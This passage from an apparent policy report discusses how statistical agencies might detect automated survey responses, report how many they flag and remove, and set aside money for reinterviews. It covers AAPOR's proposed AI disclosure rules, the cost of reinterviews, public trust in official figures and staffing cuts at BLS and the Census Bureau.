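A monthly notice about automated responses could be short. In the example above, the agency would report that 10,000 people's data came from the web and its tests flagged 328 of them. Interviewers reached 239 of the flagged households again, and the agency filled in the other 89 with answers from earlier interviews. The agency would also list the kinds of test it used, their detection and false-positive rates, and when it last measured those rates. Finally, it would give the unemployment rate with every response kept (4.75 percent), the rate after treatment (4.52 percent) and the sensitivity range.

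The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for survey researchers, has proposed AI disclosure rules that cover only part of this. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI that researchers use themselves. Researchers would have to disclose when AI interviewed people, simulated respondents or analyzed the data, what the AI did, and whether humans checked its work. As of May 2026, AAPOR's members had not yet voted on these requirements.

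Rothschild and colleagues devote one paragraph to respondents' own use of AI. They suggest that instructions and disclosure can deal with people who use a chatbot to polish or write an answer, and that deceptive use calls for detection, controls and transparency. They do not require the number of suspected automated responses to be reported.

The sample statements include one for an opt-in web survey of 1,000 adults that used AI to detect fraud. It lists the warning signs, including completion times, contradictory answers and duplicate device details, and states that people reviewed the flagged cases. It doesn't give the number of responses removed or the effect on the results. In its existing code, AAPOR already asks members to describe their screening for bots and any data they excluded, so the main thing left to add is the numbers.

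The proposed item requiring researchers to report how many humans responded will be harder to satisfy than it looks. Researchers can count the forms an online survey accepted, but they can only estimate how many people responded if undetected agents submitted some of the forms.

Rothschild and colleagues also want companies that supply respondents to explain how they verify that participants are real and how many surveys each one takes. A household survey has no such supplier, so the equivalent would be for the agency to explain how it draws addresses, sends codes and handles two responses for the same home.

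Government standards are more general. Humpherson expects the UK's statistical producers to explain what problems in a survey mean for anyone using the figures, which would cover automated responses without naming them. In the United States, a study of nonresponse bias is required when a survey's response rate falls below 80 percent. Automated responses could raise the rate above that threshold, so the study would no longer be required.

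*Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports on a meeting of US statisticians at which Lynda Laughlin of the Census Bureau described using language models to classify people's jobs from what they type. This has cut the number of cases that clerks handle by about 500,000 a year. Laughlin wants agencies to know where a model's errors concentrate and how they affect published statistics. Agencies would benefit from knowing the same about automated responses. And if a chatbot writes a job description and another model classifies it, a person may never read it.

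### Openness, attackers and public trust

Because the details of a test can help someone evade it, an agency might show them only to an independent reviewer. Even the number of responses removed can help an attacker a little. Someone who sent 50 false forms and then read that the agency removed 12 responses that month would know that at least 38 got through. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing the effect of each month's removals on the estimate straight away and the exact counts only once a year.

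Public confidence may be the greater worry. Johnson cites a survey in which 52 percent of Americans trusted federal statistics. Trust was 74 percent among the 23 percent who had used them. A notice that machines may have answered 1 percent of a survey could lead to headlines about fake unemployment figures, even if the effect on those figures was less than 0.1 percentage point. It would also give politicians a reason to dismiss figures they disliked.

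Saying nothing is riskier, because problems tend to come out anyway. The British public learned about the sample of five from emails released under freedom of information law. Curtis's complaint is that employment figures don't agree. This is partly because the sources measure different things, and a clear explanation each month would answer some of the complaint. Benford's warning about the lost interviews, which included an apology and the numbers, is a better model.

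Agencies should start publishing such notices before they have a problem to report. If the first notice appears when automated responses become a serious problem, it will look like an emergency, because users won't have earlier notices to compare it with, such as two years of monthly notices showing an effect close to zero.

### Fewer people to do the work

Most of these safeguards need staff, which the agencies are losing. Johnson reports that between 2024 and January 2026 staffing fell by 13 percent at BLS and 15 percent at the Census Bureau. In September 2025, about a third of BLS's 36 leadership positions were vacant. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the White House's 2026 budget request would cut the purchasing power of the Census Bureau's regular survey budget by about 14 percent.

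Interviewers are also in short supply. The same assessment cites a finding by the Commerce Department's inspector general that the Census Bureau had no effective strategy for filling vacancies among its field interviewers. Reinterviewing 328 flagged households would cost about $49,000 a month, or $590,000 a year, at the CPS's average of roughly $150 each. Phone calls would cost less, but they would take up the time of the same people who collect the survey. The British mistake of May 2026 happened while two surveys were sharing one group of telephone interviewers.

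Outside checks cost money too. Johnson notes that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US economic output, has lacked the funds to obtain tax tabulations from the Internal Revenue Service. The American Statistical Association reports that the government closed four advisory committees in March 2025, including the Census Scientific Advisory Committee. Their members could have examined a secret detection test and vouched for it, and the United States has no independent statistics regulator to do that.

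An agency with little money would probably keep every response, since that needs no extra work, or delete whatever its software flagged. In a household survey with few automated responses, deletion would often do more harm than keeping everything, even though it is cheap and looks rigorous. If the agency can afford only one safeguard, a small random sample of reinterviews each month is a better use of the money, because it shows how many automated responses the software misses and how many genuine ones it flags.
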